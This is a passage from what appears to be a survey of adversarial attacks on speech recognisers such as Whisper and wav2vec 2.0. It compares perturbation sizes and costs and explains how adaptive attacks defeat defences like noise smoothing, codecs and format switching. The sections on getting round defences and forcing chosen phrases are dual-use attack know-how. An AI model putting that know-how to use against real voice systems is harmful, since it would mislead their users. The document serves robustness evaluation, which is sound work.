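Here E is the feature encoder, V is the vocoder and d is the change to the features. The attack is untargeted and follows the gradient through Whisper-small and the vocoder to make the correct transcript less likely. It also penalizes features that vary abruptly and too much energy above 6,000 Hz. It takes 50 steps and about ten seconds per recording.

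The attack raised the WER of Whisper-small from 4.75% to 75%, though some ordinary waveform attacks raised it further. On four versions that developers had trained to resist attacks, the rebuilt speech caused a WER of 67% to 71%, while the best waveform attack reached only 30% to 39%. The vocoder itself added little error, since the WER was just 6.6% when Liao and colleagues left out the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser. The attack also worked when the speech was played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones, with a WER of 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech played the same way.

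Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered recordings to be indistinguishable. Listeners in Qin and colleagues' test, which differed from this one, judged two copies of the same recording to be identical about as often. The volunteers' transcripts of the altered speech had a word error rate of 5.5%.

Liao and colleagues write that "exact norm matching is not meaningful" between this attack and attacks that add noise or a short sound to the recording. They instead discarded settings that scored below 2.5 on any of three automatic measures of speech quality, then compared the most damaging remaining setting of each attack. This is a loose requirement, because the original speech scored between 3.07 and 3.76.

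Their 10% limit is also a norm, but it measures a change in WavLM's features, so the same 10% could sound quite different with another encoder. A tester can search for the smallest d that causes an error, but can't compare the result with the size of an ordinary δ.

### Forcing the attack to be audible

*Dompteur* uses masking for defence. Eisenhofer and colleagues accept that attacks will sometimes succeed, but want them to be audible when they do. Their version of Kaldi zeroes any part of the spectrum that is less than Φ dB above the hearing threshold. It also removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. They retrained the recogniser on filtered speech so that it would learn to work without the missing parts.

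The original masked attack failed completely against this system because the filter removed the sounds the attack relied on. Eisenhofer and colleagues built a stronger attack that takes the filter into account when computing the gradient. They tried it on 50 recordings with four step sizes and kept the quietest successful attack for each recording.

| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR | WER on ordinary speech |
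|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, unmasked attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB | 5.90% |
| Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB | 5.90% |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB | 6.10% |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB | 6.45% |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB | 7.37% |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | none | 7.83% |

The paper's main result is that the defence makes the attacker add 24.33 dB more noise. That figure compares the average of 37 successful masked attacks on Kaldi with the average of two successful attacks on Dompteur with Φ = 12.

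At Φ = 0, the filter removes only what the hearing model predicts to be inaudible. Every attack still succeeded at this setting, with perturbations just 2.4 dB louder than those of the unmasked attack on Kaldi. Most of the protection therefore comes from raising Φ, which also removes faint sounds that people can hear. Removing those sounds makes the recogniser less accurate on ordinary speech.

In an online listening test with 355 people, a statistical model based mainly on which version of a recording they heard accounted for 82% of the variation in their quality ratings for speech. But the versions included the original recording and one that Eisenhofer and colleagues had deliberately made worse than all the attacks, so part of that 82% comes from differences unrelated to the defence.

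## How small and how costly attacks are on tested models

Attackers have made undefended recognisers output chosen phrases at average SNRs from 14 dB to about 45 dB. The first success takes about 20 iterations on some models and several hundred on others. This spread comes partly from the models and partly from the attack, the target phrase and how researchers count.

### Units of cost

Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, record two iterations of each attack. The first hit is the one at which the recogniser first outputs the target phrase, and the best hit is the one that produces the best successful example of the run.

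The iteration count at the first hit excludes the iterations spent making the perturbation quieter. It also depends on the starting settings, because a loose initial limit on the peak makes early success easier. The count at the best hit includes the work of making the perturbation quieter but omits later iterations, which the attacker must also run because a better example might still turn up. Neither count exists for an attack that fails.

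Counting gradient evaluations instead of iterations makes attacks on the same model comparable, but a gradient through Whisper large (1,550 million parameters) takes far more arithmetic than one through Whisper tiny (39 million). Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *MORE* that a gradient step takes two to three times as much computation as just running the model.

An attack's running time in seconds covers all of its computation, but it depends on the graphics card and the number of recordings processed at once. Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech took an hour per example, but a few minutes per example when they processed ten together.

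Attackers without access to a model's gradients usually measure their effort in queries, the number of times they run the model and read its output. This measure leaves out the computing they do between queries and counts a query that returns a full table of probabilities the same as one that returns only a transcript.

Testers can easily overlook preparation when they use any of these units. Some attackers train a separate network to generate perturbations. Each new perturbation then takes a single run of that network, so the effort per recording looks tiny unless the tester includes the training.

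### One attack on twelve models

Pizzi and colleagues used the same attack on twelve models, which makes their results easier to compare than most. They trained four architectures in three ways each: a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser with CTC, two encoder-decoders with convolutional and recurrent layers, and a Transformer. Recurrent layers process the frames in order and carry information forward from one to the next. All the training used 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The first way used only the original recordings, the second added copies 5% slower and 5% faster, and the third included speed changes, background noise and simulated echo.

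They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 300 recordings per model, with up to 3,000 iterations per recording, for a total of at most 10.8 million gradient evaluations across all models.

| Model and added training data | WER in ordinary noise | Exact target phrase | Iterations to first success | Relative peak level | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, none | 5.4% | 100% | 155 | −35.4 dB | 18.5 dB |
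| wav2vec 2.0, speed | 5.1% | 99.6% | 343 | −29.6 dB | 14.1 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, speed, noise and echo | 5.1% | 100% | 158 | −35.4 dB | 18.3 dB |
| Recurrent A, none | 19.5% | 88.3% | 454 | −27.2 dB | 9.3 dB |
| Recurrent A, speed | 20.0% | 86.0% | 323 | −27.5 dB | 9.5 dB |
| Recurrent A, speed, noise and echo | 11.5% | 74.0% | 479 | −23.9 dB | 6.7 dB |
| Recurrent B, none | 21.1% | 98.3% | 107 | −42.0 dB | 19.4 dB |
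| Recurrent B, speed | 20.0% | 99.6% | 113 | −41.1 dB | 18.8 dB |
| Recurrent B, speed, noise and echo | 14.4% | 96.0% | 186 | −37.7 dB | 15.9 dB |
| Transformer, none | 19.9% | 100% | 19 | −56.3 dB | 28.9 dB |
| Transformer, speed | 19.5% | 100% | 18 | −54.5 dB | 27.2 dB |
| Transformer, speed, noise and echo | 18.9% | 100% | 20 | −54.9 dB | 27.6 dB |

Architecture affected the size of the perturbation much more than training did. Without added training data, the perturbation's peak averaged 27.2 dB below the speech's peak on recurrent model A and 56.3 dB below it on the Transformer. For speech with a peak of 10,000, the perturbations would peak at about 436 and 15 units, respectively.

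The two recurrent models are 15 dB apart, although they use the same type of acoustic network. Model A has a vocabulary of 5,000 word pieces and a Transformer language model, while model B has a vocabulary of 1,000 and a recurrent language model. Either difference could contribute to the gap.

Noise training helped some models more than others. On recurrent model A, it cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 74% and made the perturbations 3.3 dB louder. On model B, the success rate hardly changed, but the perturbations became 4.3 dB louder and the attack needed 186 iterations instead of 107 to first succeed. On the Transformer, the perturbations became only 1.4 dB louder.

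For wav2vec 2.0, noise training made almost no difference, but training with speed changes alone made the perturbations 5.8 dB louder and more than doubled the iterations needed for the first successful attack. This is hard to explain, because the noise training included the same speed changes. The study has only one model for each combination of architecture and training, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

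The two architectures that improved most against the attack also improved most in ordinary noise. But accuracy in noise is a poor guide to which architecture better resists the attack. The wav2vec 2.0 models made by far the fewest errors in noise, yet the attack succeeded on them nearly every time. The Transformer and recurrent model A had almost the same WER in noise, but their perturbation levels differed by 29 dB.

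The published iteration counts probably understate the effect of noise training on recurrent model A. In that test, 78 of the 300 attacks failed. If each failure had counted as 3,000 iterations, the average would be at least 780, so the published average of 479 can't include failures in this way. If 479 is the average for successful attacks only, counting each failure as 3,000 iterations gives an average of 1,134, compared with 751 for the version without added data. This is an increase of 51%, compared with 5.5% in the published averages.

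Failures may also affect the measured sizes. The attack lowers its peak limit only after a success, so the size of a failed attack's perturbation depends largely on the starting limit. If the averages cover all 300 examples, as the paper describes, some of the apparent increase in the perturbation needed on recurrent model A comes from the larger number of failures.

Pizzi and colleagues later expanded the study in *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*. Its demonstration page shows three attacks on different versions of a recurrent model, each targeting the sentence "yes my dear watson i have solved the mystery". The version trained without added data outputs that exact sentence at a segmental SNR of 25.8 dB. The noise-trained version outputs "yes my dear child i am afraid of the elements", even though its perturbation is louder, at 22.3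 dB.

### Recurrent networks, Transformers and pretraining

Olivier and Raj had found a similar gap between recurrent networks and Transformers in 2022. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 recordings for each of seven models, with 5,000 iterations. They chose whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the original. The table also has results for a genetic attack, which needs no gradients. This attack keeps a population of perturbations, selects those that do the most damage, and combines and changes them over 2,000 rounds. LSTM is a common type of recurrent network.

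| Model | Exact target phrase | SNR of targeted attack | WER without attack | WER under genetic attack at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| LSTM with CTC | 91% | 23 dB | 6.2% | 24.3% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB | 4.1% | 21.6% |
| Transformer with CTC | 100% | 40 dB | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours of transcribed speech | 100% | 35 dB | 6.3% | 13.2% |
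| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 100% | 35 dB | 3.5% | 16.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 100% | 32 dB | 2.9% | 11.1% |

The encoder-decoders needed louder perturbations than the CTC models of the same type, by 9 dB for the LSTMs and 3 dB for the Transformers. Each encoder-decoder shares its encoder with the corresponding CTC model, so the comparison is fairly well controlled.

The LSTMs seem much more robust than the Transformers here, but untargeted PGD did more damage to the LSTMs. This reversal, which Olivier and Raj found hard to explain, means that a ranking of models under one attack may not hold under another.

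The two wav2vec 2.0 base models had the same average SNR, although one was trained on nearly ten times as much transcribed speech. Both were pretrained on the same unlabelled recordings, which let attackers reuse perturbations from one model on the other. At an SNR of 25 dB, untargeted perturbations reused this way caused a WER of 80% to 84%. Some targeted attacks also partly transferred, with a WER of 48% to 61% against the target phrase, compared with at least 85% for model pairs without this shared pretraining.

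Olivier and Raj also attacked the pretrained network without using transcripts. They used 500 iterations to push its internal representation of the altered recording away from that of the original. At 30 dB, the perturbations raised the WER of the 960-hour base model from 3.5% to 49%, but hardly affected the LSTMs, the Transformers and the large wav2vec 2.0 model. The attacker needed no gradients from the finished recogniser, so counting only gradients through that recogniser would leave out all 500 iterations.

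### Whisper

In their second 2022 study, Olivier and Raj degraded Whisper's transcripts dramatically, or made it output a sentence of their choice, at SNRs of 35 to 45 dB. They also easily made the multilingual models fail by fooling Whisper's language detector.

*Decoding Deception* (G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) reports that, on one A100 graphics card, the untargeted attack takes about two minutes per recording and the targeted attack on Whisper medium takes about 25 minutes. The untargeted attack runs 200 iterations and the targeted one 2,000, at roughly 0.6 to 0.75 seconds per iteration, so nearly all the extra time comes from the extra iterations. Running the targeted attack on 500 recordings would take about 208 hours on one card.

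Gao and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 500 recordings from each of two datasets. They used fixed limits of 0.002 and 0.0035 on the change to any sample (about 66 and 115 units on the 16-bit scale), which gave average SNRs of 35 and 30 dB. The table shows the WER on LibriSpeech.

| Whisper model | No attack | PGD, 35 dB | MORE, 35 dB | PGD, 30 dB | MORE, 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 6.7% | 93.2% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 94.7% |
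| Base | 4.9% | 88.7% | 88.4% | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Small | 3.6% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| Medium | 3.0% | 64.8% | 64.0% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| Large | 3.0% | 33.3% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 60.9% |

Larger models made fewer errors at the same SNR. Gao and colleagues cut each transcript to the length of the correct one before computing the WER, then capped the WER at 100%. This removes most of the errors from extra words, so the figures can't be compared directly with ordinary WERs.

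MORE begins with 50 PGD steps that make the correct transcript less likely. It then tries to make the decoder repeat itself and to stop it from producing the end-of-transcript token. On the four smaller models, MORE caused about as many errors as PGD. On Whisper large at 35 dB, it raised the WER to 54%, while PGD raised it to 33% and three other gradient attacks to at most 34%. Testing with only those four attacks would have considerably overestimated the model's robustness.

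MORE also made Whisper large output an average of 301 tokens instead of 22. This extra decoding falls on whoever runs the recogniser and is separate from the computation needed to find the perturbation. Gao and colleagues estimate that it increases the arithmetic per recording 13.7-fold, but the true increase is smaller because their calculation leaves out the encoder, which does the same work however long the transcript is. However, they also found that running time rises almost in proportion to the number of tokens.

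Long transcripts also make the attack take more computation. Each step computes the loss for a transcript twice as long as the last one the model produced, and part of the decoder's computation grows with the square of the length.

G and colleagues tried to reduce the computing time of attacks by using FGSM, which they report takes less than ten seconds per recording. One of their targets was a distilled version of Whisper large-v3, a smaller model trained to imitate the original. At ε = 0.001, its WER rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%. At ε = 0.06, it reached 37.7%, compared with 64.8% for Whisper tiny. For both models, the attack changed the logarithmic frequency features instead of the waveform, so these values of ε have no direct equivalent in audio samples.

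The SNRs in the paper are unreliable. A tenfold increase in ε should lower the SNR by 20 dB, but in the main results it falls by only 9.5 dB between ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. For wav2vec 2.0, which G and colleagues attacked through the waveform, the main results list 32.0 dB at ε = 0.01, while the data poisoning results list 21.6 dB for the same ε. The second figure fits the arithmetic. At ε = 0.06, the SNR should be about 6 dB instead of the 21.6 dB in the main results, so the perturbation is much louder than reported.

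FGSM takes little compute, but it is also a much weaker attack. At a listed SNR of 34.8 dB, it raised the WER of Whisper tiny from 5.60% to 5.66%. Gao and colleagues used PGD on recordings from the same dataset and reached a WER of 93% at 35 dB. The comparison is complicated because FGSM changed the features and PGD changed the waveform, but a single step clearly causes only a small fraction of the errors that an iterative attack can.

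### Targets and languages

An attack can usually be quieter if the target resembles the original. G and colleagues give five examples of targeted PGD on the distilled Whisper model, with 350 iterations and five to ten minutes of computing. Changing "Hey alexa" to "Hey roger" worked at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 30 dB. Changing "A cold, lucid indifference reigned in his soul" to "Google cancel my schedule" took a louder perturbation, at 15 dB. The three targets that shared words with the original had SNRs of 22 to 31 dB, and the two unrelated ones had 15 and 18 dB.

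Markert and colleagues tested how target length affects attacks on English and German versions of DeepSpeech, running 40 attacks of 1,000 iterations each for every kind of target. All attacks succeeded when the target was about as long as the original sentence, half as long, or the original sentence with a negation added. When the target was 50% longer, one of the 40 attacks failed in each language. Carlini and Wagner had also found that longer targets needed slightly louder perturbations.

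German was easier to attack than English. The first and best successes came significantly earlier in German for all four kinds of target, and the perturbations were significantly quieter for three of them. However, changing only one speech sound took less work in English. A second stage, which hid the perturbation under the speech, showed no consistent difference between the languages.

These results may have little to do with German itself. The German recogniser was trained on about 162 hours of speech and the English one on about 1,000. The German WER was also nearly twice as high (15.1% compared with 8.3%). Markert and colleagues argue that WER alone can't explain the difference, but they tested only one recogniser per language, so they couldn't separate the effect of the language from that of the training data. Olivier and Raj's wav2vec 2.0 results suggest that the amount of transcribed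 speech doesn't always matter, although the two models they compared had the same pretraining.

### Attacks without gradients

Without gradients, an attacker can estimate the slope for one audio sample from two queries, so a full gradient for ten seconds of audio takes 320,000 queries. Query-only attacks therefore use rougher searches and usually end up with louder perturbations. Olivier and Raj's genetic attack raised the WER by only 7 to 20 percentage points at 20 dB. G and colleagues estimated slopes for randomly chosen samples, using only transcripts. They reached a WER of at least 50% on every recording, but at SNRs of 1.5 to 4 dB, where the perturbation has 40% to 71% as much energy as the speech. In the most direct comparison of query counts, the tests by Wilbrand Peña and colleagues described earlier, an evolutionary search on the waveform needed about 35 times as many queries as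 PGD. Some researchers, including Biolková and Nguyen, limit queries in advance, so their success rates apply only to that limit.

### Published sizes and costs

The table lists the main results for undefended models. Where it gives a measured WER, the perturbation size is the limit the tester set, not the smallest perturbation that works.

| Study and model | Year | Goal and result | Size of perturbation | Cost per recording | Access |
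|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | 2018 | Exact phrase, 100% | Relative peak level −31 dB | Up to 5,000 iterations, about an hour | White-box |
| Olivier and Raj, LSTM encoder-decoder | 2022 | Exact phrase, 66% | SNR 14 dB | 5,000 iterations | White-box |
| Olivier and Raj, Transformer with CTC | 2022 | Exact phrase, 100% | SNR 40 dB | 5,000 iterations | White-box |
| Olivier and Raj, seven models | 2022 | Untargeted, WER 11–25% | SNR 20 dB | 2,000 genetic rounds | No gradients |
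| Olivier and Raj, Whisper | 2022 | Untargeted or chosen sentence | SNR 35–45 dB | About 2 minutes untargeted, 25 minutes targeted | White-box |
| Pizzi and colleagues, recurrent model A, no added data | 2024 | Exact phrase, 88% | Relative peak level −27 dB | First success after 454 iterations, 3,000 at most | White-box |
| Pizzi and colleagues, Transformer, no added data | 2024 | Exact phrase, 100% | Relative peak level −56 dB | First success after 19 iterations, 3,000 at most | White-box |
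| G and colleagues, distilled Whisper | 2025 | Untargeted, WER 38% | ε = 0.06 on frequency features | 1 gradient, under 10 seconds | White-box |
| G and colleagues, distilled Whisper | 2025 | Chosen phrase, five examples | SNR 15–31 dB | 350 iterations, 5–10 minutes | White-box |
| G and colleagues, Whisper | 2025 | Untargeted, WER at least 50% | SNR 1.5–4 dB | Number of queries not given | Transcripts only |
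| Gao and colleagues, Whisper tiny, PGD | 2026 | Untargeted, WER 93% | SNR 35 dB | Not given | White-box |
| Gao and colleagues, Whisper large, MORE | 2026 | Untargeted, WER 54% | SNR 35 dB | More than 50 iterations | White-box |
| Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, Whisper tiny, PGD | 2026 | Any change to the transcript, 100% | Spectrogram distance 0.045 | 200 queries, 16 seconds | White-box |
| Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, Whisper tiny, evolutionary search | 2026 | Any change to the transcript, 99% | Spectrogram distance 0.106 | 7,039 queries, 362 seconds | No gradients |

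## When a costly attack shows that a model is robust

Testers often call one recogniser more robust than another because an attack needed a louder perturbation, or more computing, to fool it. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The attack came close to the smallest perturbation that works.
2. Its cost reflects the model and not the attack's settings.
3. The measure of size tracks what matters, such as whether listeners notice.
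4. The attacker in the test is the one the model has to withstand.

The computing time an attack takes is weaker evidence of robustness than the size of the perturbation it needs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) imagine two defences that are equally robust, even though one takes a second to attack and the other takes ten. An attacker can wait, buy more graphics cards or find a faster method, but none of this helps if no small perturbation works.

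The amount of computation an attack needs matters to an attacker who has to alter live speech or thousands of recordings. But a limit of this kind holds only for current methods and hardware. One defence randomly resized and padded images, and its designers dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, from 32.8% under the designers' best attack.

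### When the gradient is useless

An attack can fail because the gradient gives it no useful direction, even though a small change to the audio would fool the model. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated. Rounding, randomness and saturation can all cause them.

Rounding can make a model easier to fool while making it look impossible to fool in a naive test, as the two-sample example from earlier shows. The score gap there was G = 10 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and the smallest successful perturbation had a Euclidean norm of 2. Suppose the original samples are whole numbers, and the recogniser now first rounds every sample to the nearest whole number. G is then constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows the gradient cannot move away from the original recording. But lowering the first sample by just over 0.5 and the second by just over 1.5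 gives changes of −1 and −2 after rounding, which brings G to −1. That perturbation has a norm of about 1.58, smaller than the 2 needed without rounding.

If the model adds fresh noise each time it runs, the gradient becomes unreliable. The attacker computes each gradient for a different random version of the model, so one step may undo the previous one.

Multiplying a model's final scores by 20 can be enough to saturate it. Greedy decoding still gives the same transcript, so the smallest successful perturbation is unchanged. But a score gap of 10 becomes 200, and the probability of the wrong transcript drops to about e⁻²⁰⁰. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the loss for the correct transcript has zero gradient. An attack that uses the gradient of the score gap instead still works.

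Athalye and colleagues studied nine image-classifier defences presented at a 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

They list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
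- The attack sometimes fails even when the perturbation can be as large as the attacker likes.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger size limit does not lead to more successes.

The first sign came from tests by Żelasko and colleagues, in which a one-step gradient attack did more damage to their Transformer than a seven-step one. Both attacks were designed to produce a target phrase rather than to maximise errors.

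The 78 failed attacks on one of Pizzi and colleagues' noise-trained models are also ambiguous. Either no perturbation below the attack's starting limit works, or the search missed one that does, and a tester can't determine which from the success rate alone.

A model that shows none of the five signs may still have obfuscated gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as sufficient, since it doesn't cover every case.

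### How testers adapt the attack

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. When a step has no useful derivative, such as rounding, Athalye and colleagues run the model as it is but compute the gradient as if that step were a smooth function. The simplest choice is the identity function, which leaves the signal unchanged. Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea for MP3 compression.

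In the rounded two-sample example, the identity recovers the slopes 3 and 4. The attacker moves along the same line and succeeds at (−1.125, −1.5), which has a norm of 1.88. This is larger than the true minimum of 1.58, but it still shows that rounding has not made the model more robust. The attacker has to keep the real rounding when running the model. When Athalye and colleagues ran the model with the smooth function instead, the attack became many times weaker or stopped working.

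One defence turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy, but an attack using a smooth approximation reduced accuracy to zero with the same limit on perturbation size.

When a defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws at each step. Ten draws were enough to reduce accuracy to zero again, this time for a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. The designers had tested this defence only with single-step attacks.

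Averaging over ten random draws makes each step of an attack take ten times as much computation. Randomness can therefore increase the computation an attack needs tenfold without making the necessary perturbation any larger.

### Settings, measures and attackers

Running an attack with the same settings on every model gives a fair comparison only if the settings suit all the models equally well. Olivier and Raj's attack worked poorly on Whisper until they gave the first token extra weight in the loss. If they had kept the original loss to match the other models, Whisper would have looked more robust than it is. It is fairer to put equal effort into tuning the attack for each model.

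Measuring a perturbation's size by its energy can also mislead. Listeners in Ettenhofer and colleagues' test preferred masked perturbations to unmasked ones, even though the masked ones had far more energy, so an attack that needs more energy to fool a model may not be any easier to hear. Some attacks, such as the one that rebuilds speech from altered features, don't add a quiet signal at all.

A tester can answer this objection by claiming only that the model is more robust to perturbations with a small Euclidean norm. That claim is useful and may be true whatever listeners hear, but it doesn't support a broader one. Athalye and colleagues note that training image classifiers against perturbations that change each pixel only slightly gives limited protection when the attacker measures the size of the perturbation another way.

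The choice of attacker can even reverse a ranking of defences. *TransferBreaker* compares ways of fine-tuning a public recogniser so that attacks computed on the public version don't work on the private one. One method trains only on attacks computed on the public model. The paper's full method adds attacks that combine gradients from both models, and a penalty that keeps the internal representation of attacked speech close to that of the original speech. The table shows the WER of Whisper medium on Polish. In the last column, the attacker knows the defence and has used it to train a similar model on other data.

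| Fine-tuning | No attack | Attack computed on the public model | Attack computed on the attacker's copy of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6% | 86.7% | Not given |
| Attacks on the public model only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| Full method | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

The simpler defence does slightly better against the attacker who knows only the public model, but much worse against the one who knows the defence.

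White-box tests avoid some of this uncertainty. An attacker with full access can do anything that a less informed attacker can, so the true white-box minimum is never larger than the smallest perturbation the less informed attacker can find. But models ranked by white-box minimum may rank differently against weaker attackers, and a white-box result is little guide to how likely an attack is in practice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that researchers have evaluated attacks less strictly than defences.

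### Randomised smoothing

*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) tests a defence in which the recogniser transcribes 16 copies of each recording, each with random noise added. A program called ROVER then aligns the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. Voting on whole sentences would not work, because 100 noisy copies typically produce 100 different transcripts.

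The noise would normally cause many errors, so Olivier and Raj either fine-tuned the recogniser on noisy speech or filtered out some of the noise before transcription. They then ran a targeted attack on 100 recordings. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with audio samples scaled to between −1 and 1.

| Version of DeepSpeech 2 | WER without attack | SNR of the targeted attack |
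|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Fine-tuned, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 14 dB |
| Filtered, σ = 0.01 | 17% | 10 dB |
| Fine-tuned, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 8 dB |
| Filtered, σ = 0.02 | 31% | 5 dB |

The perturbation's amplitude is about nine times as large at 8 dB as at 27 dB. The fine-tuned versions lose a moderate amount of ordinary accuracy, and the filtered ones lose a lot.

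The noise may have only obscured the gradient without making the model more robust. To counter this, Olivier and Raj averaged the gradient over 16 noisy copies at each step. This made untargeted attacks only slightly stronger, raising the WER from 29% to 34% at an SNR of 35 dB and from 66% to 70% at 20 dB.

Better evidence comes from versions of the model fine-tuned on noisy speech but run without added noise. These have no randomness to confuse an attacker, yet the targeted attack still needed an SNR of 19 dB after training with σ = 0.01 and 15 dB after training with σ = 0.02. More than half of the improvement over the undefended model therefore comes from the training. Running the model with noise accounts for the remaining 5 and 7 dB, respectively. Those gains are less certain, because 16 draws may be too few for an accurate gradient. A tester could check by increasing the number of draws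 until the result stops changing.

The figures for the filtered versions are even less certain, because the attacker treated the filter as the identity function. An attack with a better approximation might have found quieter perturbations.

However, the attacks on the defended models did not fully succeed. Their transcripts had a WER of 4% to 8% against the target phrase, compared with zero for the undefended model. Producing the exact phrase every time could have required even louder perturbations.

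The targeted attack on the fine-tuned models needed 14 and 8 dB with or without the vote, so the vote itself added no measurable protection against it. The vote did reduce ordinary errors.

The improvement is real but limited. An untargeted attack at an SNR of 25 dB made the undefended model's transcripts completely wrong. At the same SNR, the fine-tuned model with σ = 0.01 had a WER of 59%, but its WER reached 100% at 15 dB.

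### Switching number formats

An attack on a recogniser running in one number format often fails when the same model runs in another. Pizarro and colleagues used this as a defence in 2026, choosing at random among three formats for each recording. Choosing at random has almost no effect on accuracy on ordinary recordings. A CTC model for German had a WER of 9.18% with random formats and 9.19% with its usual format.

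The defence stopped about 43% of attacks on that model when the attacker didn't expect the switch. The rest worked, partly because the random choice matches the attacker's format a third of the time.

The effect probably comes more from how the attack works than from the model's robustness. Minimal adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any small change can undo them, as Carlini and Wagner found with random noise. An attacker who expects some variation can push the example a little further past the boundary.

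Pizarro and colleagues tested this by averaging the loss over all three formats. The adapted attack produced the exact target phrase every time. The table gives the average segmental SNR for the three German CTC models, each trained in a different format.

| Training format | Ordinary attack | Attack on all three formats |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 19.0 dB | 18.0 dB |
| 16-bit, more precise but with a smaller range | 19.7 dB | 17.4 dB |
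| 16-bit, less precise but with a larger range | 20.0 dB | 18.8 dB |

The attacker needed perturbations only 1.0 to 2.4 dB louder, and part of that increase may come from a shorter search. The adapted attack ran for 1,000 iterations of three gradients each, while the ordinary one ran for 4,000 iterations of one gradient each. Knowing about the defence therefore let the attacker remove nearly all of its benefit without computing more gradients.

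Comparing the transcripts from different formats can also help detect attacks, since ordinary recordings give nearly the same transcript in each. Pizarro and colleagues combined this with an earlier detector based on unusual uncertainty in the recogniser's output probabilities. An attacker could make one combined version do no better than guessing, but only by lowering the segmental SNR to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, where the perturbation is clearly audible.

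Results for the earlier detector are a reason to be careful with such figures. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher, 2023) also found that evading it took very loud perturbations, which lowered the average segmental SNR on a German wav2vec 2.0 model from 20.6 to −12.1 dB. In the 2026 tests, an attack on the same kind of detector used much quieter perturbations, with an SNR of 14.5 to 15.3 dB on similar models. The results aren't directly comparable, because the two attacks targeted different statistics and the newer one didn't evade the detector completely. But a gap of more than 26 dB suggests that much of the extra noise in the 2023 result was due to the attack and not the detector.

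### Neural audio codecs

A neural audio codec compresses speech into a short list of codes and then rebuilds the sound from them. Running speech through a codec before transcription might remove a perturbation. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested this in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, using three codecs that work by repeated rounding. The first table of codes, or codebook, gives a rough match to the sound, and each later one encodes what the earlier ones missed. A codec that uses few codebooks discards a lot of detail, including some of the speech, while using more codebooks preserves more of both the speech and the perturbation.

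They tried between 2 and 32 codebooks against three untargeted attacks, all with the same limit on the largest change to any sample.

The simplest attack did not account for the codec. With perturbations limited to 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, it raised the word error rate (WER) of Whisper base to 38.5% without a codec. The WER was 19.6% with MP3 and 10.5% with EnCodec using six codebooks. A medium number of codebooks often worked best.

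The next attack included the codec but treated it as the identity when computing the gradient, and it averaged over small random changes. The codecs looked even better against this attack. At a limit of 0.005, the WER with EnCodec was 7.1%.

That result should make a tester suspicious, because the attacker knew about the codec and could make changes five times as large, yet caused fewer errors than an attacker who didn't know about it. Prescott and colleagues found that the attack had made only modest progress on the loss it was optimizing. The identity is a poor approximation here because it ignores which codes the codec chooses.

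Their third attack replaces the choice of the nearest code with a weighted average of all the codes in the codebook. For a sound r and codes e₁, e₂ and so on, the weight of code j is proportional to

exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ)

With a large τ, many codes contribute, and the average changes smoothly as the sound changes. As the attack lowers τ from about 1 to 0.1, the nearest code increasingly dominates the average, as in the real codec. Prescott and colleagues used the smooth version only for finding the perturbation, then tested it on the real codec.

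This attack caused substantially more errors when the number of codebooks was small or medium, and the advantage of a medium number largely disappeared. The WER often fell or levelled off as codebooks were added, although the pattern varied between codecs and recognisers. A developer who used either of the other attacks to choose the number of codebooks could have picked a poor setting. Even the strongest of the three attacks may understate the problem, because Prescott and colleagues used one τ schedule throughout instead of tuning it for each codec.

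### Ordinary noise and computed noise

The codec study also measured the undefended recognisers' WER under random noise of the same maximum size as the computed perturbations. The table shows the results.

| Largest change to any sample | Whisper, random noise | Whisper, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, random noise | wav2vec 2.0, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
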